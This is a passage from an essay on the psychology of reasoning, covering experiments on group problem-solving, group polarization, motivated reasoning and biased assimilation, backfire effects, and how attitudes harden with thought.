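The calculation depends heavily on the first figure. Some studies put individual success nearer 20%. At that rate, 67% of groups of five would contain a solver, so few of the groups' correct answers would have to be discovered through discussion. It is safer to count the solvers, as Trouche, Sander and Mercier did in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). They gave Swiss students this problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul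 is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes either way. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

Working alone, 22% of the students solved the problem, and 63% had the right answer after discussion. Eleven of the 22 groups contained someone who had solved it alone, and all eleven adopted the correct answer. In five of those groups, a single solver persuaded people who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. Three of the other eleven groups found the right answer even though every member had started with a wrong one. Most successes in this experiment therefore came from persuasion rather than discovery. The researchers excluded one other group, whose solver did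 not persuade the rest, because its members reasonably argued that a widower is neither married nor unmarried.

### Arguments or confidence

A group may adopt the right answer because the member who has it sounds confident, rather than because she argues well for it. Earlier research supported this suspicion. Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek gave pairs easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs in which the more confident partner was right adopted her answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs in which she was wrong. Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson found that confident members swayed groups whether or not they were right, and that a member who alone had the right answer tended to keep quiet if she doubted herself.

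Trouche, Sander and Mercier pointed out that some unconfident "solvers" in such studies might have guessed a multiple-choice answer and had no argument to offer. They tried to count only answers based on real understanding, and in their first experiments they separated the argument from the person who made it. Forty-two students in Paris worked on three trick problems, including the bat and ball. After each one, they read a printed argument from an earlier participant, without any tone of voice or phrases such as "it's obvious". Participants who had been wrong and read a sound argument switched to the right answer in 18 of 40 cases. Those who had been right and read an argument for the tempting wrong answer switched in none of 35 cases.

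The second experiment gave the problem about Paul and Linda to participants recruited online. Of the 166 who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 switched after reading one argument against it, and 62 of those could then explain the right answer themselves. None of the 19 who had been right changed their minds. Among the more confident half, 42% switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, so confidence did not seem to make people harder to persuade. The researchers also altered the question so that "cannot be determined" became correct, and showed participants the same argument for "yes". Only one of 26 accepted it, so people were responding to the argument's logic and not just to its wording.

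Face to face, people can show how sure they are and answer objections. In four of the eleven Swiss groups with a solver, she was not the most confident member, but she prevailed in all four. The students then worked on two new problems alone. The answer to the second was "cannot be determined", so they could not solve it by repeating the "yes" they had just learned. Of the students, 39% solved both, well above the 22% who had solved the original. But only 31 of the 55 who left the discussion with the right answer solved both new problems. The others may have agreed without fully understanding, or may have understood the original problem without seeing how to apply the lesson to another.

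Ten-year-olds did much the same. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups of French schoolchildren that included a child who had solved the problem ended up with the right answer. On a similar problem later, children who had heard the answer from a classmate did about as well as children to whom the experimenter had explained it.

Transcripts of group discussions are consistent with this account. Participants typically abandon their first answer once they understand the argument for the right one, and Moshman and Geil concluded that their groups had reasoned together instead of imitating one another or yielding to pressure. The transcripts are also evidence against the idea that groups simply defer to their cleverest member. General intelligence correlates only modestly with success on the card task, so the cleverest member is not reliably the one who solves it.

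Extra effort probably doesn't explain why groups do better. Psychologists have long known that people in groups tend to leave the effort to others, a tendency known as social loafing. Paying people to solve the card task alone makes them try harder but doesn't help them solve it.

Money can also help groups learn without face-to-face debate. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion with competitive auctions, in which participants had conflicting incentives. They learned the card task as well as members of ordinary groups did, and could apply what they learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu credit information pooling and feedback on payoffs. However, traders find out from their payoffs how well they are doing, while people in a discussion usually don't get such feedback.

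### Online chats, larger crowds and other countries

Most of these experiments come from Mercier and his collaborators. An independent team in Britain got more mixed results when it collected 500 text chats in which online groups of two to five people discussed the card task. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the chats in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* to compare them with discussions among language models. Participants earned a quarter of a point for each card they judged correctly, so the most common wrong answer (E and 4) scored 0.5. The average score rose from 0.59 before discussion to 0.71 after it, and 63.8% of groups improved on their members' average starting score.

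A harder test is whether a group can do better than its best member, a result psychologists call an assembly bonus. This is possible because members can be right about different parts of a problem. One may see that the 4 is irrelevant, and another that the 7 matters. Sperber and Mercier, in *Reasoning as a social competence*, note that groups sometimes achieve it. In the online chats, 18.4% of groups finished above their best member's starting score, and 47.8% finished below it. This measure is strict because it averages the members' final answers, so one unconvinced member can pull the group below its best starting score even if the best starter keeps her answer.

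In the same data, one correct member often failed to convince the whole group. Of the 96 groups in which exactly one member began with the fully correct answer, only about a third finished with every member giving it. Nearly 20% of participants who began with the right answer gave it up, whereas none did in Trouche, Sander and Mercier's experiment after reading a printed argument for the wrong one. The chats averaged 28 messages of about nine words each, so members who alone had the right answer may have had too little room to explain it.

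Groups in the chats nevertheless often found right answers that none of their members had started with. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford, 2024) reports that in 44% of the groups where at least one person finished with the right answer, nobody had started with it. This contradicts the common claim, repeated in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, that small groups succeed provided one member already has the correct insight.

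Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, ran a much bigger experiment at a science festival in France, with 1,958 visitors in 33 groups averaging nearly 60 people. The visitors sat in a grid and thought in silence for five minutes. They then talked to their neighbours, at most eight people, for ten minutes, and wrote down an answer every minute. On the problem about Paul and Linda, at most 17% of the answers in each group were right at the start, and at least 75% were right at the end. Across this problem and a version of the bat and ball problem, a majority was right in two of 13 groups before discussion and in all 13 afterwards.

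Ten minutes of discussion also gives people ten more minutes to think, which could itself improve their answers. In an earlier experiment, Nicolas Claidière, Emmanuel Trouche and Mercier addressed this by letting some participants see their neighbours' answers without speaking. Participants who could talk improved faster.

Western students are unusual in many ways, so Mercier and his colleagues also studied other populations. They found that discussion improved reasoning among Japanese participants, on both the card task and problems like the one about Paul and Linda, and that arguing also helped people in a Maya population in Guatemala. The gap between groups and individuals on the card task is smaller in later studies than in Moshman and Geil's, but it is still large.

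| Study | Problem | Right alone | Right with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil (1998) | Four cards | 9% | 75% |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu | Four cards | 9% | 50% |
| Mercier and colleagues (2016), Japan | Four cards | 20% | 63% |
| Trouche and colleagues, Swiss students | Paul and Linda | 22% | 63% |
| Mercier and Claidière | Paul and Linda | 12% | 84% |
| Mercier and Claidière | Bat and ball | 41% | 91% |

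### What a group needs

In a later chapter on collaborative reasoning, Moshman grants that groups can also be less rational than their members, depending on their size, their circumstances, and whether people respect reasons and one another.

The division of labour requires real disagreement, because people who share a view will all look for reasons on the same side. The online chats support this. Among groups in which nobody began with the right answer, the average score rose by 0.05 when all members gave the same first answer, by 0.10 when they gave two different answers, and by 0.14 when they gave three. Karadzhov and colleagues found that larger groups gained more, but that group size predicted nothing further once they accounted for the number of different first answers. But when one member began with the right answer, the whole group adopted it less often if there was more disagreement,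 about half the time with two different answers and about a fifth of the time with three.

Members also need a shared interest in being right. Someone who gains by misleading the others has no reason to give up a bad argument, and the others have reason to distrust her good ones. Participants in most of these experiments had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. The auctions suggest that people can do without a shared interest if they can see from their payoffs who was right, but many real disputes offer no such feedback.

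Finally, someone must be able to show that the answer is correct. According to Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis, who studied groups solving mathematical problems, the solver needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate her answer, and the others need to know enough to recognize it as correct.

One of the problems in the experiment with ten-year-olds met these conditions poorly. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He has made €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for more than he sold it for feels like a loss that cancels the first gain. Only eight of the 13 groups that included a solver gave the right answer, and confident members often led their group to the wrong one. Trouche, Sander and Mercier suggest that solvers could add up the sums but could not explain what was wrong with the tempting answer.

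Chess gives a less tidy test. In *DeliChess*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) had 107 online groups discuss three puzzles each, choosing among five possible moves. The best move earned 1 point, the second best a half, the third a third, and so on. The average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552 after discussion. Scores improved in 157 of the 321 discussions, stayed the same in 50 and fell in 114. They rose most on tactical puzzles, in which a player can often show a forced win move by move. They rose least on endgames, although precise calculation matters there too, so ease of demonstration cannot be the only explanation.

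Questions of fact fall somewhere in between, since people can offer evidence for a number without proving it. Mercier and Claidière asked some of their French crowds how many goals players scored in the 2010 World Cup. Discussion cut the average person's error from 96 goals to 52. But it did not consistently improve the average of each group's answers, because people with extreme guesses moved towards the middle from both sides. Mercier and Claidière also asked how much compensation a worker should receive for losing a little finger, but they drew no firm conclusion because the question has no correct answer.

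### When everyone already agrees

Discussion among like-minded people often makes their opinions more extreme, an effect psychologists call group polarization. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that French secondary-school pupils, who generally approved of President de Gaulle and had reservations about Americans, held both attitudes more strongly after discussing them. David Myers and George Bishop then grouped American high-school students by how racially prejudiced they were. After discussion, the prejudiced groups became more prejudiced and the unprejudiced groups less so.

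Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein explained this with persuasive arguments theory. Each person knows only some of the possible arguments on a question. People who lean the same way mostly know arguments for that side, but not all the same ones, so when they talk, each hears new reasons for what she already thinks. Suppose each of five people knows two arguments in favour of a policy and one against, with no overlap. If they share everything, each ends up with ten arguments in favour and five against, so the surplus grows from one to five. If they mention only the arguments for their own side, as the myside bias predicts, each ends up with ten in favour and one against. The theory also predicts that a group whose members already know the same arguments should hardly shift, because they have nothing new to tell one another.

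The main rival explanation is social comparison. On this account, people want to be seen as holding the approved view at least as firmly as everyone else, so they shift once they learn where the others stand, even if they hear no arguments. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found evidence for both processes, with a larger effect for persuasive arguments.

Persuasive arguments theory fits Mercier and Sperber's account well, because members of polarized groups do only half of the divided labour, producing reasons for one side that nobody examines critically. This is why some groups appoint a devil's advocate. A listener who judges each new argument fairly can still end up with a lopsided opinion if she hears only one side.

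Yet like-minded groups do not always drift further into error. Mercier and Claidière asked other crowds how many elevators the Empire State Building has, and nearly everyone guessed far below the true figure of 73. After discussion, the average guess rose in all six groups, though it should have fallen if discussion had simply strengthened the shared tendency. The three Swiss groups that solved the problem about Paul and Linda despite starting without a solver had also all agreed on the wrong answer at first. On a problem like that, one member can overturn the consensus by asking what follows if Linda is married and what follows if she isn't, whereas an argument about de Gaulle can rarely overturn a consensus.

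## Motivated reasoning and unequal standards of evidence

Reading good evidence from both sides should keep a person from drifting to one side as like-minded groups do, but not if she takes the evidence she likes at face value and searches the rest for flaws. Psychologists disagree about how much of this motivated reasoning comes from people's wishes and how much from their existing beliefs.

### Wanting the truth and wanting a particular answer

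Most later work relies on the social psychologist Ziva Kunda's distinction between accuracy goals and directional goals. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) defines motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a reasoning task. This definition is hard to apply to language models, although some researchers now use the term for them. A person with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion. Both goals influence which beliefs and rules of thumb people use. People with accuracy goals use the ones they consider most appropriate, and people with directional goals use the ones most likely to give the answer they want.

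Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes more serious without making any answer more attractive. For example, Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund told some participants that their evaluation of a person would affect that person's life. Participants with these goals relied less on first impressions, and less on ethnic stereotypes when they graded essays. Time pressure had the opposite effect. However, wanting to be accurate helps only people who know a better method and recognize it as better. It does little against hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it would happen. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston also found in 1984 that urging people to be unbiased did not make them unbiased.

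The two goals can be hard to tell apart even in a careful experiment. In one that Kunda describes, participants who expected to go on a date with a man were more careful than others in working out which factors affected his choice of women. The researchers attributed this to wanting to know what he was like. Kunda points out that the participants may also have wanted to believe that he preferred women like them.

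Kunda argues that people with a directional goal, meaning a particular conclusion they want to reach, try to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer, and adopt it "only to the extent that reason permits". A student who hopes to do well at university may recall her successes more readily than her failures, and may construct a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because she does not notice that her hope influenced which memories she recalled, or that she could have justified the opposite conclusion if she had wanted to. If she finds no support for the conclusion she wants, she has to accept the unwelcome one.

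Kunda's limit is that people can believe what they want only if they have reasons a neutral observer would accept. The argumentative theory would predict this, since someone preparing to face an audience would need such reasons, whereas someone who only wanted comfort would not. But people who cared about both truth and comfort would need them too, so the limit does not favour the theory over its rivals.

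### Stopping early or searching on

Kunda's account mainly concerns which memories and rules people retrieve. Motivation may also affect when people stop checking, so that they accept a welcome conclusion as soon as it looks adequate but keep checking an unwelcome one.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in 1992. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert later described their experiments in a newspaper column, which Decision Science News quoted in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a paper strip that supposedly detected a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The experimenters told half of them that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and the other half that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the result was good news for the first half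 and bad news for the second.

The participants with bad news waited much longer before accepting that the test was finished. They were also more likely to test themselves again, thought of more unusual events that might have spoiled the result, and rated the test as less accurate. In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with discouraging information about him. According to Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News, those who disliked the student "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day". Those who liked him kept turning over cards in search of something good.

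Kari Edwards and Edward Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, apply the same idea to arguments about public issues. They propose that reading an argument automatically brings some related beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader then deliberately searches her memory for material against it. What she finds affects how strong she judges the argument to be. If the argument fits her beliefs, she skips the search.

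On the disconfirmation account, arguments people disagree with should take them longer and bring more thoughts to mind than arguments they agree with. Kunda's account, as Edwards and Smith read it, predicts no such difference, because people search memory for support for their own view whichever argument they have just read.

Edwards and Smith surveyed 112 students at the University of Michigan and picked seven issues on which opinion was fairly evenly divided. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students read one short argument on each side of each issue. One argument against the death penalty was that it creates a chance of sentencing innocent people to death, and one in favour was that an executed person will never commit another crime. The students rated how well each conclusion followed from its premise, and Edwards and Smith stressed in the instructions that this was a different question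 from whether they agreed. The students then had three minutes per issue to write down whatever thoughts came to mind about one of the two conclusions.

On five of the seven issues, students with strong opinions rated the arguments against their side about half as strong as those for it. They also spent significantly longer reading the opposing arguments, and the thoughts they listed about conclusions they disagreed with were mostly refutations. On the other two issues, death sentences for minors and checks on drivers' blood alcohol, neither the ratings nor the reading times differed significantly. The reading times favour the disconfirmation account over Kunda's, but they do not show that the students' wishes influenced their reasoning. Edwards and Smith say that their model includes no explicit motive. In it, a conflict with an existing belief is enough to start a search for refutations,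 whether or not the reader cares about being right.

### One study for the death penalty and one against

Edwards and Smith started from the best-known experiment on the subject, by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979). Guess and Coppock (2020) reconstruct it in detail in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and selected 48 with firm opinions, half in favour and half against. Every participant read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates in neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method was paired with which finding.

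Participants first saw a card with only the result, then read the details, others' criticisms and the replies. They rated the studies, and any change in their own opinions, on scales from −8 to 8.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well researchers conducted the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well researchers conducted the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing the study that found deterrence was | 1.4 | −2.1 |
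| How convincing the study that found none was | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 |

Lord and his colleagues called the unequal ratings "biased assimilation". They also concluded that mixed evidence had moved the two groups' views further apart, an effect psychologists call attitude polarization.

When they saw the result cards, supporters and opponents both reported moving towards the result on the card. They diverged after reading the details and criticisms, which gave them material to argue against the evidence. Supporters then reported that even the study finding no deterrence had made them more favourable (by 0.7), and opponents reported that the study finding deterrence had made them less favourable (by 0.9).

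Bayes' rule gives a standard for what fair readers would have done. It uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reader multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio of each new result, meaning how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that a supporter gives the claim that the death penalty deters murder a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4, and an opponent gives it 0.2, or odds of ¼. The favourable study has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the unfavourable one a ratio of ⅓. After reading both,

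supporter: 4 × 3 × ⅓ = 4
opponent: ¼ × 3 × ⅓ = ¼

so both are back where they started. If each counts only the congenial study, the supporter's odds rise to 4 × 3 = 12, a probability of about 0.92, and the opponent's fall to ¼ × ⅓ = 1/12, a probability of about 0.08. The distance between them grows from 0.6 to about 0.85, although each has read the study they accepted correctly.

Lord and his colleagues measured polarization by asking people how much their opinions had changed. Later researchers compared people's opinions before and after the reading. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that did this has found polarization. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded that real shifts from moderate to extreme opinions are infrequent. They suspected that thinking about the topic does more to produce these shifts than the evidence does.

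### Knowledgeable partisans

The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge thought that earlier researchers had missed polarization for two reasons. Many had used arguments too bland to provoke anyone, and many had measured opinion with a single question, on which people who already gave the most extreme answer could not show that their views had become more extreme. For *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge took arguments from the publications of interest groups and measured opinion with six questions.

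They ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. For one issue, each student saw a board of 16 hidden arguments, labelled only by source, and could open eight. For the other, the student rated the strength of four arguments for and four against. They told students to be even-handed throughout, so that the students could explain the controversy to others afterwards.

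The students were biased toward their own side, and those who did best on a 17-question test of political knowledge were the most biased. The best-informed third took 70–75% of their arguments from sources on their own side. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control opened on average six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. Students who knew a lot or felt strongly spent four to seven seconds (25–50%) longer on arguments against their view than on arguments for it. When Taber and Lodge asked participants in the second experiment to list their thoughts, participants listed more about opposing arguments, and almost all of those thoughts were hostile. Students who knew little and had weak opinions showed little bias.

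To test for polarization, Taber and Lodge fitted a line that predicted each student's later opinion from the earlier one. A slope above 1 means people on both sides became more extreme. Among students who rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.27 for the best informed and 1.02 for those with the weakest opinions. The students who had judged or chosen arguments most unequally became more extreme, while the most balanced did not.

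Taber and Lodge attribute the effect of knowledge to informed people having more information to use against arguments they dislike. The effect is hard to reconcile with the view that bias comes from limited ability, since informed people should then be less biased. The polarization result is weaker evidence. Most of the groups had only about 40 students, and some of the differences pass only a lenient statistical test. No group answered the opinion questions twice without reading anything in between, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the arguments.

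### When a fair reader distrusts a study

People who believe something on good grounds have a reason to doubt a study that contradicts it. If a careful experiment seems to show that heavy objects fall upwards, the sensible conclusion is that somebody made a mistake. It may therefore be rational to rate evidence against a well-founded belief lower than evidence for it.

A simple model shows how much this defence can justify. Suppose half of all studies are sound and always find the truth, and the other half are so flawed that their results amount to a coin toss. A study then supports a true claim with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ and a false claim with probability ¼, so the likelihood ratio is 3, as in the example above.

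The supporter starts at 0.8, reads one study on each side, and rightly remains at 0.8. The favourable study can be sound only if the claim is true, and in that case it is sound with probability ½ ÷ ¾ = ⅔, so she should think it sound with probability 0.8 × ⅔ ≈ 0.53. The unfavourable study can be sound only if the claim is false, so its probability is 0.2 × ⅔ ≈ 0.13. Although she has updated correctly, she now considers the study she agrees with four times as likely to be sound as the other one. By the same reasoning, the opponent considers the unfavourable study four times as likely to be sound as the favourable one.

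Unequal ratings like those that Lord and his colleagues found therefore do not prove unfairness. The supporter would make a mistake, however, if she then discarded the unfavourable study as probably unsound. Her low opinion of the study follows from her prior belief, which she has already counted, so discarding it would count that belief twice and leave her at 0.92.

The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra (2016) also argue, in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, that polarization is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence. Guess and Coppock explain that Bayes' rule allows this when people disagree about how probable a given result would be if the claim were true. For instance, a reader may think that states adopt the death penalty when murder is already common. She would expect high murder rates in those states even if executions deter, so she learns little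 from a study that reports them. If she gives the study a likelihood ratio of 1, she ends at 0.92 without judging the evidence unfairly.

An observer who sees only her final opinion cannot tell her apart from someone who ignored the study because they disliked it. It would help to know whether she would have raised the same objection to the method if she had liked the result. Lord and his colleagues partly tested for this by pairing each method with each finding, so an objection to one of the two methods cannot explain why supporters preferred the study that found deterrence. A background belief that gives a reason to discount only one kind of result, such as the belief that murder was already common, might still explain it.

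Taber and Lodge accept that somebody who has thought carefully about an issue may reasonably trust her own opinion over a claim from a political opponent with reasons to mislead. But they also argue that a person who bends all new information to fit what she already thinks cannot respond to the world.

### Separating wishes from expectations

Critics in the 1970s raised the same objection to the whole idea of motivated reasoning, pointing out that people might draw flattering conclusions only because their existing beliefs made those conclusions more plausible. Kunda reports that some theorists came to think no experiment could settle the matter, since any result could be explained either with or without motivation. Ditto and Lopez's enzyme test is open to this objection, because a student who feels well has good reason to doubt a test strip indicating that she is ill.

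Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, gave them false scores, and then revealed that the scores had nothing to do with performance. Participants who had received high scores still thought they were better at the task than those who had received low scores thought they were. Wishful thinking cannot explain all of this, because participants with low scores also went on believing them. One explanation is that participants had already thought of reasons for their scores, and still believed those reasons after learning that the scores were false.

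Mercier and Sperber rely on a later experiment, by Corey Guenther and Mark Alicke (2008), in which wishes did make a difference. Participants did a simple perceptual task that they were told measured "mental acuity", an invented trait supposedly linked to intelligence. They were told that they had done well or badly, and a few minutes later that this feedback was false. Those who had heard good news kept much of their raised opinion of themselves, while those who had heard bad news completely dropped their lowered opinion. If people only had trouble unlearning things, both groups should have kept some of what they had heard, and if they relied only on their earlier expectations, both should have returned to them.

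Social psychologists have also tried to remove the motive without changing the belief. They ask people to reflect on something they value about themselves, which makes being wrong less threatening but gives them no information about the issue. People then judge evidence against their views less harshly, so part of their resistance seems to come from protecting an identity. The size of that part remains uncertain, and Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, still organize their review of the field around open questions.

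### Whether contrary evidence backfires

People who argue hard enough against unwelcome facts might end up more convinced of the belief those facts contradict. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a "backfire effect" in 2010. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found there.

The backfire effect has mostly failed to replicate. Wood and Porter (2018), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 participants and tested corrections on 52 issues, chosen partly because opinion on them was polarized. None of the corrections backfired. Wood and Porter conclude that people generally heed factual information even when it challenges their ideology.

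Guess and Coppock looked for backlash in opinions as well as factual beliefs. They define the effect of evidence on a person as the difference between the opinion she would hold after seeing it and the one she would hold otherwise. Nobody can observe both, so they assigned people at random to different evidence and compared the groups. Lord and his colleagues could not make this comparison, because all their participants read the same mixed evidence.

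Within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, more than 2,100 Americans saw either no graph or one of two graphs, suggesting that strict gun laws go with less or with more gun violence. Neither graph changed their views much. About 1,170 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Videos arguing for a higher wage raised the amount that opponents of an increase thought right by about $0.60 and the amount that supporters thought right by about $1.40, while videos arguing against it lowered both. About 680 people with firm opinions on the death penalty read two reports adapted from the 1979 materials, in various combinations. Reading two reports that found deterrence, rather than two that found the opposite, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents.

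Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock found that 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence. A later list of eight corrections, *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, leaves their conclusions unchanged. An average can still hide a minority who moved against the evidence. Such a minority would make opinions more spread out. Guess and Coppock found a greater spread in the minimum wage experiment, but this would also happen if some people moved further than others in the same direction.

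In the third experiment, one group of 118 people read one report on each side, as the Stanford students had in 1979. Their ratings of the two reports differed by nearly the same amounts as the students' had, and they too said they had become more extreme. But the groups that read other combinations of reports shifted their opinions towards what they read. So people can call a study poor and still give it some weight, and they can misjudge how their own opinions changed.

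There is thus much stronger evidence for the unequal ratings than for the polarization. In 2019 Ditto and his colleagues pooled 51 experiments, with over 18,000 participants, in which people judged otherwise identical information that either suited or challenged their politics. The average correlation between politics and judgment was about .25, a modest but consistent effect, and liberals and conservatives were about equally biased. The British adults who rated arguments about immigration in 2026 showed the same bias.

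A few backfire effects have held up. Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues corrected the false belief that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Fewer parents then believed it, but those most opposed to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate a future child. Nyhan and Reifler later found the same pattern with the flu vaccine. These people accepted the correction but resisted what seemed to follow from it, perhaps because they lost one reason for their view and looked for others.

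## How opinions harden when people think alone

Opinions can also become more extreme when people receive no new evidence. Kuhn and Lao suspected that thinking, more than evidence, caused shifts to extreme opinions. The social psychologist Abraham Tesser had been testing the idea since the early 1970s. In his experiments, people formed an attitude towards a person or an issue, then either thought about it for a minute or two or did something distracting. Those who thought about it were more likely to end up with a stronger version of the attitude they already had. Psychologists call this the mere thought effect.

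### Ninety seconds of thought

In Sadler and Tesser's 1973 experiment, each participant heard a recording of a partner who sounded either very pleasant or very unpleasant. Before giving their opinion of the partner, some participants had time to think about them, and others did a distracting task. Those who had time to think gave more extreme opinions of both kinds of partner. The participants also listed their thoughts and marked each as positive, negative or neutral. Those who had time to think listed more thoughts that matched their attitude than the distracted participants did, but no fewer that went against it.

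In 1975 Tesser and Conlee found the same effect with social and political issues and with news photographs. The longer people thought, the more likely their attitudes were to become extreme, and the increase was larger between 90 and 180 seconds than between 30 and 90. Jellison and Mills had found in a 1969 experiment that the effect also grows with people's motivation to think.

Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and number of cognitions as determinants of attitude change*, give the fullest numbers. Sixty-four introductory psychology students rated 30 invented people on a scale from −7 (dislike strongly) to +7 (like strongly). Half saw four adjectives for each person and half saw eight. For each participant, the experimenters picked two people the participant had rated +3 or +4 and two rated −3 or −4. Participants read each description again, handed it back, and spent 90 seconds either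 thinking about the person or answering general-knowledge questions. Then they rated the person again.

After thinking, 52% of attitudes had become more extreme, compared with 39% after distraction. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. The whole effect came from the shorter descriptions. The average change in ratings, where positive numbers mean that attitudes became more extreme, shows the same pattern.

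| | After thinking | After distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Four adjectives | 0.53 | −0.34 |
| Eight adjectives | −0.13 | −0.13 |

With four adjectives, participants who thought about the person became more extreme in their ratings by about half a point, and distracted participants became milder by a third of a point. Some of the effect may therefore come from distraction, which could make people forget why they liked or disliked someone. Tesser and Cowan doubt this, because earlier research suggested that people are more likely to forget facts that clash with their attitude, which would make the attitude stronger. A third group that rated the people again immediately would have helped to settle this.

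### A defence that nobody answers

Mercier and Sperber attribute the effect to proactive reasoning, in which people prepare to defend their opinions against challenges they expect. They distinguish beliefs that people treat as plain knowledge from opinions, which people know others may dispute. They suggest that when someone thinks about a thing she likes or dislikes, she reflects less on the thing itself than on how to defend her attitude to it. Nobody argues back, so her opinion hardens much as opinions do in a like-minded group.

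On this account, opinions can also weaken. According to Mercier and Sperber, a person who looks for arguments and finds none may adopt a weaker position that is easier to defend. So how her attitude changes should depend on what she finds.

In two later studies, Chaiken and Yates (1985) and Liberman and Chaiken (1991) had participants write a short essay about the object of their attitude instead of only thinking about it. Attitudes became more extreme, and the change was correlated with the number of arguments in the essay and the side they supported. Mercier and Sperber take this as strong evidence that reasoning may be the main cause of the effect. But the participants chose how many arguments to include, so those whose attitudes were already hardening may have included more. Writing an essay also invites people to argue a case, which thinking alone may not.

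### Beliefs that come to agree

Tesser's own explanation assumes that how much a person likes something depends on what she believes about it, and that thinking makes those beliefs more consistent with her overall feeling. It involves no imagined opponent. One belief can lead to another. Solomon Asch showed in 1946 that people who describe somebody from a list of adjectives add traits that aren't on the list. A woman who reads that a man is honest and kind may, after a minute's thought, assume that he is also generous. She then has another reason to like him, although she has learned nothing new about him.

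Some simple arithmetic illustrates why the number of adjectives might matter. Suppose an attitude is an average of the values of a person's beliefs, and that she starts from a neutral impression which counts as two beliefs worth zero:

attitude = (sum of the values of her beliefs) / (number of beliefs + 2).

If someone holds four beliefs worth 6 each, her attitude is 24/6 = 4. Inventing two more beliefs worth 6 raises it to 36/8 = 4.5. Eight beliefs worth 5 each also give an attitude of 40/10 = 4, but inventing two more worth 5 raises it only to 50/12, or about 4.2. The same number of invented beliefs changes her attitude less when she starts with more facts. Tesser and Cowan add that new beliefs are easier to generate when they have fewer facts to fit.

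The idea belongs to an older family of theories about mental consistency. One of these, Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, concerns the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. *Dependence and thought as determinants of interpersonal hostility* (Tesser and Johnson, 1974) examined a case where dissonance theory and Tesser's account make different predictions, in which people have to depend on someone they dislike. Dissonance theory predicts that they will come to dislike that person less, especially if they have time to think. Tesser and Johnson expected them to dislike the person more, because depending on someone keeps that person on their minds. The results did not fully match either prediction, but they fitted Tesser and Johnson's better.

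Simon and Holyoak (2002) describe a more general mechanism called constraint satisfaction. Each belief supports some beliefs and conflicts with others, and the mind adjusts them together until they fit. They review experiments in which people making complex legal decisions turned ambiguous material into a coherent judgment in this way.

### Telling the explanations apart

Both explanations predict that people who think will come up with more thoughts on their own side, so neither Sadler and Tesser's lists nor the essays are evidence for one over the other. Tesser and Cowan's lists fit neither explanation, because participants listed about the same number and mix of thoughts whether they had been thinking or had been distracted. The researchers attribute this to having set no time limit, which meant distracted participants could catch up on their thinking while they wrote.

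Mercier and Sperber expect people to rehearse a defence of opinions that others may challenge, but Tesser and Cowan's participants had little reason to expect anyone to dispute their opinion of an invented stranger. Their attitudes became more extreme anyway, which favours the coherence explanation. The instructions did introduce some idea of an audience, though, because one of the suggested topics was what other people would think of the person.

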